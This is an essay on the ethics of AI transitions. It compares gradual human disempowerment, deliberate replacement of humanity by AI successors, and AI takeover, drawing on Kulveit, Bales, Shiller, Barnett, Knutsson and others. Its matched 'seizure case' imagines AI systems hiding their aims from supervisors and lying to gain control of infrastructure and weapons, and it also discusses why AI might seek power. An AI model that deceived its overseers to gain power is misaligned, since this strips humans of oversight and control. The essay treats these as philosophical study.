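# Gradual Replacement and Deliberate Sacrifice in the Ethics of AI Transitions

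## What are the different ways humans could lose out to AI?

The ethics of AI transitions concerns what would be right or wrong about artificial intelligence replacing humanity as the main force shaping the world. Humans now own nearly everything of value, run governments and firms, and have the most influence over what happens next. Researchers have described several ways humans could lose this position. AI systems might seize power against human wishes. Humans might deliberately hand over control to AI successors because they think those successors would make better use of the world. Or people might adopt AI one job and one office at a time until human choices have little influence, without anyone having chosen that result.

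Most writing on these possibilities is about how likely they are and how to prevent them. Another question is whether they differ morally when the outcome is the same. A robbery, a gift and a long series of bad bargains can leave a person equally poor, but most people would judge the three differently. Whether a similar distinction applies to the loss of a whole world depends on long-running philosophical debates about doing and allowing harm, intention, harm that many people cause together, and duties to people not yet born.

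The usual terms are too vague to answer this question. Researchers often quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. It helps to start from two detailed accounts of how humans might lose their position.

### Gradual disempowerment

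Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, developed the concept as an alternative to stories of sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

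1. Large social systems such as markets and governments at present give people, on the whole, much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems run on human labour and human thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, the systems no longer need people in the same way, and deliberate control weakens too.
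4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift the same way, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly for good and possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

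The second step matters most. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders feel about them. Workers can win concessions by striking because others need their work. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less, and some treat them worse as a result. Being useful gives people protection that is easy to credit to constitutions and good intentions, because every modern state so far has needed at least some of its people.

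In the economy, the change begins with jobs. Most people get their money from wages, and their spending influences what firms produce. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, people earn less and have less influence over production. Managers hand over decisions as well as tasks, because a firm that waits for a human to approve each purchase or investment falls behind one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such a team works faster than unaided people but reflects human values less faithfully, it will still win, and important work will drift away from what people value while a human is nominally doing it.

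Culture has had a similar hidden safeguard. Ideas that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear along with those followers. Once AI can produce and spread ideas and keep the economy running, a culture can flourish even if it is ruinous for humans. In government, politicians keep their titles but come to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, then for drafting them, and then for knowing what the law is. Other AI systems carry out the laws. If AI also staffs the police and the army, the fear of popular revolt that once made rulers cautious is much weaker.

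Money buys political influence, governments write the rules for making money, and culture determines what people in business and government regard as normal. Because these systems influence one another, Kulveit and colleagues do not think one healthy system could be relied on to rescue the rest. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit writes that people who study one of these systems tend to expect another to fix the problem: the state will regulate the economy, or culture will keep the state in check. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, but the system expected to help is also losing its need for people, and helping puts it under more strain.

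Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, the human share of influence shrinks, though people may become richer. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure food, shelter or safety. Only the absolute form directly threatens survival, but the relative form can be just as permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could remain numerous and prosperous yet be permanently disempowered, if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of regaining it.

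### Doubts about the gradual model

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, accepts much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He especially likes the point about culture, but he doubts the last step, in which *all* humans lose out. If AI does the work, wages vanish, but the income goes to the humans who own the capital. Governments could tax anything the AI systems themselves earned, and people with money would still decide what culture to pay for. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, would lose power if the alignment problem had been solved, meaning that developers could reliably make AI do what they intend. These leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. They are also few in number, deal with one another repeatedly, and would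 have strong reasons to strike a bargain.

On this view, the economic and political pressures would probably make a small group of humans very powerful and shut everyone else out. Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everybody loses power even though alignment is solved, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate does not cover AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. In that case, he finds a gradual loss of human power coherent and worth attention, though still less worrying than AI that does seek power. He also expects a slow process to give people time to notice it and respond, with capable AI to help them.

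Kulveit replied to the post that people can keep their property or office but lose the power that came with it. British taxes are still collected in the name of His Majesty, though the monarch now has almost no say over them. Property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so a population living on dividends depends on the state more than one that can fall back on wages. Another commenter objected to the royal example because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the English monarchy's decline looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a better precedent in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This shows that owners can be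 bypassed, but the aristocrats lost out to other humans, so it leaves open whether every human could be bypassed. Davidson's tenfold figure is a judgement about how well a small elite would coordinate when its own position was at stake, and neither side has evidence that settles that.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he doubted, and his version relies heavily on people's beliefs. In it, people who profit from deploying AI want to think well of themselves. Successionism, the view that replacement of humanity by suitable AI would be acceptable or good, spreads partly because it lets them do so. AI companies also stop offering systems that say unwelcome things about where this is going. Another of the paper's authors suggested in the same discussion that a powerful person might knowingly accept a century of wealth and influence, after which his AI takes over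 his domain and does as it pleases. Some people may therefore take part in this kind of drift even though they see fairly well where it leads.

Davidson's other objection is that handing over decisions may not be bad at all. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better on all these counts while giving people more of what they want. Refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. The framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also allows for this view, because in it humanity can keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut has not lost control of her health in any sense she should regret. This seems right, and it means the share of decisions AI makes is a poor measure of how badly humans have done. The argument is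 weaker when humans cannot take back the decisions they have handed over.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made a different kind of criticism in August 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios take too little account of how societies behave. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, and the public in them is mostly passive. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and act on that interpretation, sometimes before the expected event occurs. A rumour of insolvency, for example, can start the run that breaks a bank. Workers also organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters when they demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. People who feel that a machine is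 taking away a freedom often fight to get it back. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is improbable because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions, and instead expects branching paths, with backlash and reversals on some and open conflict on others.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold it off, and in their more extreme scenario they liken humans to "cattle in an industrial farm". Jedlička is right that this assumption needs more argument. His historical evidence helps him less than it might, though, because he grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also allows that some paths could still end in disempowerment, or proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His critique casts doubt on whether the transition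 would be smooth more than on where it would end. Smoothness matters a good deal for the ethics, because if somebody has to put down resistance along the way, gradual replacement also involves deliberate acts by particular people.

### AI takeover

The older and more dramatic threat model is AI takeover, which the philosopher Adam Bales defines in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) as AI systems disempowering humanity by actively seizing power. This definition excludes both a coup by humans using AI and a world that AI has made too complicated for people to understand or steer. The latter is close to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

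The usual argument that AI will seize power starts from the premise that some future systems will pursue goals. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would all have reason to acquire them. These systems may also be more capable than humans in many fields, outnumber them, and already run important parts of the economy and the armed forces. Bales takes the argument seriously but considers it far from decisive, and asks what would follow for humans if it were right.

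AI could gain some kinds of power without humans losing any. Bales distinguishes *power over* someone, which is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, from *power to*, which is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something. But one party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may gain wealth, and with it the capacity to do much more, while her patients gain capacities too. The argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things, so it does not follow directly that humans will lose any.

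Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss, and each has to be argued for differently. *Domination* is AI holding illegitimate power over humans. A good basketball coach's power over the team is legitimate, and does not disempower the players, because they consent to it and it is used for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good everyday lives, with food and shelter, friendships and some sense of purpose. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops, whether that influence would have been exercised democratically or by a single dictator.

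AI systems might dominate humans to use their labour or to stop them interfering. But this reasoning holds only if the systems' abilities fall within a certain range, which Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems could not control humans, and much stronger ones might not need human labour or have reason to fear human interference. Force would also have to work better than trade, and between nations it often does not. A system with unlimited ambitions might instead take the resources people live on, without trying to dominate them. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human loss follow only from very strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

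Bales mostly leaves aside how bad each kind of loss would be, but one of his examples shows why the question is hard. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. People live well but are disenfranchised on a vast scale. In a note on a related case, where humans and AI systems share a society that the AI systems mostly control, Bales suggests that the arrangement might be just once it existed, if the systems had moral status and held more influence because there were more of them. He adds that this wouldn't mean people should want that outcome when deciding whether to create those systems.

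### Three histories with the same ending

Stories of AI takeover and gradual disempowerment usually end differently. Takeover stories tend to involve deaths, while people in stories of gradual disempowerment tend to live more comfortably. If someone judges takeover worse, it is hard to tell whether they object to how humans lost control or to what happened to them afterward. We can separate the two by comparing imagined histories that end identically.

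In one scenario, AI systems control 99 per cent of the world's resources by 2150. The human population has fallen from 8 billion to 80 million because people had few children. Nobody killed anyone or forced anyone to stay childless to bring this about. The remaining humans are comfortable and safe, but they have no realistic way of regaining control. The AI systems are the same in every version of the scenario, so the value of their existence, whatever it is, stays the same too.

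In the seizure case, AI systems hid their aims from their human supervisors and lied about what they were doing, so that by the time anyone understood, the systems controlled the power stations, factories and weapons. Resistance was hopeless, and no one attempted it. The systems kept humans comfortable and made childless life easy and pleasant, and the population dwindled.

In the decision case, which involved no deception, people in authority came to believe that AI successors would have better lives than humans do. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended replacement on this ground. The authorities transferred resources to the successors by law and encouraged small families, intending for the successors to gradually replace humanity.

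In the drift case, no one planned for humans to lose out. Firms bought AI because it was cheaper, officials used it because it was quicker, and couples who already found life full enough had one child or none. Each step looked ordinary to the person taking it. Whether people who adopt a technology this way consent to where it leads is a separate question.

The numbers are stipulations, not forecasts. By rough arithmetic, a fall from 8 billion people to 80 million by 2150 without extra deaths would require women to average well under half a child each for about a century. South Korea's lowest recorded average by 2023, among the lowest anywhere, was about 0.7 children per woman. The fall has to be this steep for the end state, in which a remnant of humanity survives, to count as replacement.

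In Bales's terms, all three histories end in disenfranchisement but not incapacitation, since the survivors can still build good lives. In each, the AI systems could also control humans if they chose to. But only in the seizure case did AI systems exercise power over humans on the way to this outcome, by deceiving them into doing what they would otherwise have refused to do.

Matching the cases like this leaves out a great deal, above all killing. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, with roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction. AI systems might kill people to make their victory more secure, or destroy human habitats in the course of a vast industrial expansion. It is less likely that they would actively want people dead. John Clark Levin, replying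 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a sharper split between relatively few deaths and total extinction, and his figures put expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 per cent. Both writers say these are guesses. Greenblatt also gives a reason to think a takeover could be bloodless. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people might be enough to spare them from the expansion.

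The gradual route is not reliably gentle either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive for long once disempowered. And if Davidson is right, real drift would more often leave a few humans on top than leave AI holding 99 per cent of everything. So judging the seizure case no worse than the drift case would show only that the route makes no difference by itself, setting deaths aside. It would not show that an actual takeover is no worse than actual drift.

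### Bad, wrong and blameworthy

People who ask whether one of these histories is "worse" than another may mean different things. They may be asking how bad the outcome is, which depends on how much of value the world of 2150 contains and how much it has lost. They may be asking whether any person or group acted impermissibly. Or they may be asking who is to blame, which depends on what those people knew, what they intended, and how free they were to do otherwise.

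The answers come apart in ordinary life. A surgeon who operates on good evidence and with proper care may lose the patient. The outcome is terrible, but she did nothing wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has acted impermissibly although nothing bad came of it. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because somebody switched the labels has done something she had conclusive reason not to do, and on one common way of speaking she acted wrongly, but hardly anyone would blame her. (Some philosophers prefer to judge an act by what the agent had reason to believe, and they would say that she acted permissibly.)

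The same gaps could appear in the three cases. The drift case might be a very great loss even though no single person did anything impermissible. In the seizure case, the AI systems wronged humanity only if they can be held responsible in the way a person can. If they cannot, any blame must fall on the people who built or deployed them. In the decision case, the officials acted sincerely and for the sake of others, which might reduce their blame without making their actions permissible.

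Two families of moral theory connect these questions differently. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. In its simplest form, an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have led to a better outcome, counting everyone's interests. Blaming someone is also an act to be judged by its outcome, so a consequentialist can think that someone acted wrongly and that blaming them would do no good.

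Deontology is the family of views on which some kinds of act, such as killing, are wrong even when they produce the better outcome. Deontologists call these moral bars constraints, though most of them care about outcomes too. They hold, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs. Deontologists disagree about what the constraints are. One dispute is over the doctrine of doing and allowing, on which people need a stronger justification for doing harm than for allowing equal harm.

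## If the end state is the same, why would the route matter?

Someone who judges only by the world of 2150 would rate the three histories equally. In each, the same AI systems hold the same resources, and the same 80 million people live in the same comfort. All three histories ended well if the AI systems have better lives than the missing humans would have had, but they may have ended very badly if the systems feel nothing. Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity starts from the quality of the resulting lives, so it is a good test of the limits of this way of judging.

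### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the frailties and vices that afflict humans.
3. We should make future generations much better off when this would cost us relatively little, even if it changes who is born.
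4. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if they went to artificial creatures, and humanity could come to an end in relative comfort.
5. So once such creatures are possible, we should replace ourselves with them.

The first premise covers consciousness, emotion, friendship, creativity and whatever free will humans have. Shiller takes it for granted, apart from a brief argument in a footnote that artificial neurons in the right structure would produce behaviour like ours, and probably experience too. The second premise rests on our evolutionary origins. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and it left us with ageing bodies, desires we can't satisfy and a readiness to be cruel, none of which a designer would need to copy.

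Most of the argument's moral content is in its third premise, the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller supports it with a more widely accepted principle, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids us to improve our own lives if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us. This principle applies even when our choice changes who is born, as in the non-identity problem. Someone who heats the planet for profit can't excuse himself by pointing out that the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. Shiller then asks why anyone would accept a duty not to make the future much worse but reject a duty to make it much better when that requires little sacrifice.

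One answer is that making the future worse is doing harm, while declining to improve it only allows people to have worse lives than they might have had. Shiller calls the distinction between doing and allowing "highly suspect". He thinks it is appealing partly because it often coincides with another distinction, between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Neither of his principles refers to anyone's intentions, so this second distinction can't justify accepting one and rejecting the other.

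Another answer is that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. But a policy lowers someone's well-being only if that same person would otherwise have had more. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations they produce different people altogether. We can then only compare two different populations at different levels of well-being. Shiller argues that a duty not to choose the lower level is hard to tell apart from a duty to choose the higher one.

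In a footnote, Shiller considers the possibility that history is already heading somewhere, and that we have a duty not to divert it towards less well-being but no duty to divert it towards more. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio uses the term "moral inertia" for a related idea, the moral pressure to leave a process alone instead of redirecting it from one group of people to another. Shiller replies that such ideas make sense only if we can say where history would go without us. When the future depends on exactly what we do, there may be no fixed course to divert.

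This reply is weaker than it looks. Small policy changes affect which individuals are born, but not usually whether they are human. If the officials in the decision case had passed no laws, people would presumably have gone on having human children, and it seems natural to say that the officials diverted that course. Shiller could answer that by then there was no neutral option, because building AI successors, restricting them and ignoring them would all lead to very different worlds. That may be true once AI runs much of the economy, but it is less convincing when applied to the first officials who propose the idea.

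Shiller's other argument doesn't depend on trajectories. Almost any large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any policy. The good must therefore count too. It might count for much less than the harm, but even a steep discount may not help Shiller's opponents, because the utopia he has in mind could last indefinitely. They would do better to question whether living people would really lose little. Many people want grandchildren, or want the things they worked for to stay in human hands.

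Shiller concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race", but his proposal is much milder than this wording suggests. He rules out forcing the change on people who don't want it, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, in a "gradual petering out of humanity", and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He takes no position on whether anyone has a duty to take part, and he doesn't want to stop people having children. He claims only that replacement would be the good and decent thing for humans to do as a species. He would allow a token number of humans to remain for diversity, so the 80 million survivors in the matched cases would fit his plan.

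The replacement Shiller imagines is therefore both chosen and gradual. It differs from drift because somebody intends it, not because of its pace. It might be just as slow as drift and feel much the same to most of the people living through it.

Shiller's argument is based entirely on future well-being, yet he also limits how we may bring that future about. His premises partly explain these limits, since they apply only when living people would lose little, and force would usually make them lose more. But the deception in the seizure case reduced living people's well-being very little, and the premises don't clearly rule it out. To object to it, Shiller would need another reason, perhaps the kind of right to autonomy he mentions when discussing having children.

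Shiller answers the objection that imperfection gives life depth by arguing that designers can include the most useful amount of it, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. He also argues that even if medicine could one day perfect humans, starting afresh would probably still be easier, and humans would still need a great deal of farmland. He allows that sceptics may read his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions is false. They might deny that we could ever know an artificial mind was conscious or that we owe much to future generations, or they might hold that humans have irreplaceable value.

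Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives one account of what that value might be. He proposes that an agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, after multiplying each individual's well-being by how closely connected that individual is to the agent:

S = Σ c × w

Here *w* is an individual's well-being. The connection, *c*, measures from 0 to 1 how much that individual carries of what makes the agent distinctive, such as memories, projects and relationships. A utilitarian sets *c* at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks instead divides the credit for each piece of information among all who carry it, so a hundred trillion equally contented AI systems with the same generic knowledge add no more through that knowledge than one would. A whole community that applies the formula to itself counts replacing its members with a vast number of strangers as a loss.

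Shiller would probably see favouritism in this. He warns that attachment to our own kind has led to well-known biases in favour of our own sex and race. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a similar charge in 2015, when he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Scott Alexander replies to Page's charge in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams, but few people would call it prejudice to fight them. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify fighting. This is a good reply to anyone who would welcome the fleet, but it doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, because the successors he describes don't kill or rob anyone.

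### Barnett and the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, has defended a future closer to the drift case. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the essay he was commenting on, compares humans in an AI economy with the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, as Duvenaud does. The new wealth came from factories, canals and railways, and over the next 100 to 200 years the landowners became a minor force. Barnett agrees that humans will probably lose power in a similar way, but he doesn't think this has to be bad.

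Barnett points out that aristocrats were individuals, with no single interest in keeping their class dominant. Many gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. He says they came to care more about other people's well-being than about their class's dominance. He suggests that humans might likewise grow richer as AI gains power, come to see sophisticated AI systems as people, and let them take control of the future as we let our children. He objects, however, to AI seizing power by force. In a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he also distinguishes a world where humans receive less than 1 per cent of income but live well from one where they are poor and oppressed. He thinks the first is acceptable and roughly what we should expect.

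Readers of the essay disagreed about how the aristocrats fared. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied with counterexamples, including the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and argued that we notice the families who kept their wealth and forget those who lost everything to conquest, land reform or revolution. There were perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in 18th-century Europe, so a few grand British families are a poor sample. Nobody in the discussion had figures on what happened to a typical landowning family.

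Barnett's comparison works best for countries where the change was peaceful, but even there it leaves out the most troubling feature of the matched cases, in which the human population falls by 99 per cent and most of the gains go to beings of another kind. The aristocrats' children survived, and could go into business, marry into manufacturing families and enjoy modern medicine. Their class lost its power, but they belonged to the society that gained from the change. A closer parallel would be an aristocracy that lived very pleasantly, had hardly any children and left its estates to strangers. There may be nothing wrong with that, but we can't infer this from the history of the Industrial Revolution.

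Barnett suggests that humans could join the AI systems by uploading themselves to computers, which would make the two cases much more alike. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, doubts that people and AI will merge by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and a brain rewired enough to keep up might no longer be the same person's brain. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

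The aristocrats also owed something to their tenants and workers. Those people already existed, and the nobility's privileges came partly at their expense, so sharing power with them helped to correct an injustice. Unbuilt AI systems have suffered no injustice, and declining to create them doesn't deny anyone a fair share. Barnett can point out that most of us think children should inherit the world, even though they don't exist when their parents decide to have them, but parents may still decide how many children to have.

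One reader asked whether Barnett was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. If people change their values until they care about the winners, any takeover will look good to them afterwards. This is a particular problem for drift, because people's values may change along with the balance of power, which would make their later approval weak evidence that the outcome was good. In the decision case, the authorities approved of the successors before giving them power.

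### Going extinct and being extinct

A distinction from the ethics of extinction helps clarify these disagreements. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity comes to an end, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Dying and being dead differ in the same way, and someone may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both. Some humans survive in the matched cases, so humanity has not gone extinct, but the loss of control also involves a process and a state that follows.

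Torres groups views about extinction into three families. On *equivalence views*, all the badness lies in Going Extinct. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible only because of the suffering and the lives cut short. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. The decision and drift cases therefore contain nothing bad, as long as the dwindling generations are content and don't despair at being among the last. The seizure case also involves no early deaths, and perhaps very little suffering, so by these measures it may be no worse.

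People who hold an equivalence view can still condemn the seizure. They believe we can judge extinction entirely by ordinary moral ideas about how to treat the living, and by those ideas it is wrong to lie to people to take their power. On this view the route matters a great deal, because it is the only thing to assess.

*Further-loss views* also count the value that disappears with humanity, such as future happy lives, art, science and unfinished projects. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Someone who agrees with him may find the decision and drift cases nearly as bad as the seizure case, since the lost future is the same in all three and so large that a deception adds little. The size of the loss depends on whether the AI systems continue what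 was valuable. Some philosophers count any descendants with a comparable moral status as part of humanity, even artificial ones, and might see all three cases as a change of generations. Someone who cares about human music and human families would consider all three disastrous.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild. In the matched cases, 1 per cent of the original population remains but lacks the control it would need to recover. Most of the loss that worried Parfit could therefore occur while millions of people are still alive.

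People with *pro-extinctionist views* think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, because human lives contain so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other living things. Most of them would still forbid anyone to bring extinction about by killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. He and others like him could welcome the fall in human numbers in all three histories but would have reason to prefer the decision case, where the authorities were open about the aim. But a pessimist who wants less suffering gains nothing if AI systems suffer in our place. Shiller also thinks humanity's end could be an improvement, but only if something better replaces us.

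### Killing everyone to make room

If a good enough aftermath outweighs everything else, it could outweigh a horrifying process. Philosophers have long used this point against negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. They argue that a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do so, since the dead don't suffer. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) turns this argument against traditional utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering and have often used it themselves.

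Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines, and total well-being would then be slightly higher. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if Earth were already a paradise with no suffering. Dale Jamieson described a similar problem in 1984, but philosophers have rarely discussed it since.

Utilitarians might reply that replacement isn't so objectionable. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and asks why we wouldn't step down in favour of beings wiser and more peaceful than we are. But Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may be thinking of a peaceful and gradual change. Tännsjö's picture makes the result attractive, but it doesn't make the killing more acceptable. Knutsson adds that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer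 shoots a person about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness doesn't seem to be a good enough reason to kill.

They might also reply that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life, because such plans can go wrong and people usually achieve more of what they want by compromising. Knutsson agrees that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best by traditional utilitarian standards. He doesn't think this is guaranteed, because someone might one day be confident enough in an AI system's values for the calculation to favour killing.

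A more indirect defence is that people do the most good by following ordinary moral rules and developing characters that would never let them kill. Knutsson answers that this doesn't change the standard of right action. If killing everyone would have the best results, it is still the right act by that standard, even if a person with the best character would refuse to do it.

Knutsson aims to show that traditional utilitarians can't use the argument as a reason to prefer their own theory to negative utilitarianism, and he doesn't claim to have refuted either. But readers who think it would be wrong to kill everyone for a slightly happier world have already accepted that the route matters. They may still disagree about whether deception without killing, as in the seizure case, is wrong enough to affect the verdict.

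Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* offers an explanation of why the route matters by separating two fears about Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. One is that it would kill people, rob them and overthrow their government, and the other is that its values would shape the future. Carlsmith thinks people confuse the two, so he imagines a growing group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone, however pointless it found the hobby. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AI to be like this.

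In the matched cases, strange values might shape the future by any of the three routes, but only in the seizure case did AI systems trick people out of their power. Carlsmith's example gives a reason to treat that case differently. It is less reassuring about the drift case, because a society that tolerated paperclip collectors might stop tolerating them once the collectors owned 99 per cent of everything.

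### What a consequentialist can say for the route

A consequentialist can still care how AI gains control. An outcome includes everything that follows from an act, and the world of 2150 is only the last part of it. If people in the seizure case spent decades afraid of what the AI systems would do next, their fear makes that history worse than the others, even though the end state is the same.

Uncertainty gives consequentialists further reasons to care about the route. We stipulate how the matched cases end, but people choosing a real route don't know where it leads and may want to turn back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the existential danger of gradual change is permanently losing the means to revise how we govern AI. Handing a task to a machine isn't by itself a danger of that kind.

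Being able to reverse a handover matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world run by AI successors is worth 100 if they are conscious and live well, and nothing if they feel nothing, while a world in human hands is worth 40. People think there is a 70 per cent chance that the successors are conscious. An irreversible handover then has an expected value of 70, so it looks better than keeping control. If people could instead hand over provisionally, find out whether the successors are conscious, and take back control if they are not, the expected value would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40, or 82. The option to turn back is therefore worth 12, minus any losses from waiting or from mistakes along the way, even if nobody ends up using it.

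A gradual transition leaves more time to learn, as Davidson pointed out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but the extra time helps only if someone is looking for problems and can still act on them. In the drift case, a firm that buys a cheaper accounting system has no reason to ask whether the software is conscious, since it doesn't think of itself as choosing humanity's successors. By the time the question seems urgent, people may have lost the power to act on the answer. In that case the expected value is back to 70, even though the change took a century.

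Deliberate replacement could do better than drift in this respect. The authorities could run trials, publish the results and keep the power to stop. But the officials in the decision case might be so sure of themselves that they made the transfer irreversible at once. If humanity were gradually dwindling, as Shiller imagines, a generation that changed its mind could have more children, if it still controlled enough resources to support them.

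The route can also give people evidence about their successors. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force. An AI system that lied its way to power has shown that it will lie, so people have less reason to expect their comfort to last. Hendrycks makes a similar point about how AI systems might judge one another. A system that discards humans once they are weak gives other systems reason to think it would discard them too when they become outdated, as every system eventually does. He admits that a bad reputation is rarely enough to prevent betrayal.

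This evidence has limits. The descendants of violent conquerors have lives as worthwhile as anyone else's, so a brutal takeover wouldn't prove that the successors' lives had no value. A peaceful transition can also be misleading. The AI systems are the same in all three matched cases, so those in the drift case would presumably have deceived people too if they had needed to. Nobody found out because the need never arose. The authorities in the decision case could learn more by testing the systems in situations where they would gain from lying. Alexander thinks the work of making successors we could be proud of is the same work that would let us trust them with decisions about humanity's fate.

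These reasons grow weaker once people know the outcome. The survivors in 2150 can see how the AI systems live and how humans have fared, so the chance to learn or turn back is no longer useful to them. If they still resent the lies the AI systems told their grandparents in the seizure case, they may object to the lies themselves.

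## What separates doing harm from allowing it?

Someone who objects to lying in itself has to distinguish her own lies from the lies she fails to prevent. Suppose she could stop two colleagues from lying by telling one lie herself. If every lie she could have prevented counts as hers, refusing makes her responsible for two lies instead of one, and the rule against lying becomes a rule to minimize the number of lies. The philosopher Fiona Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, argues that this happens to every constraint unless its defenders have some way to distinguish among the bad consequences of their behaviour. Many deontologists do this with the doctrine of doing and allowing, according to which doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

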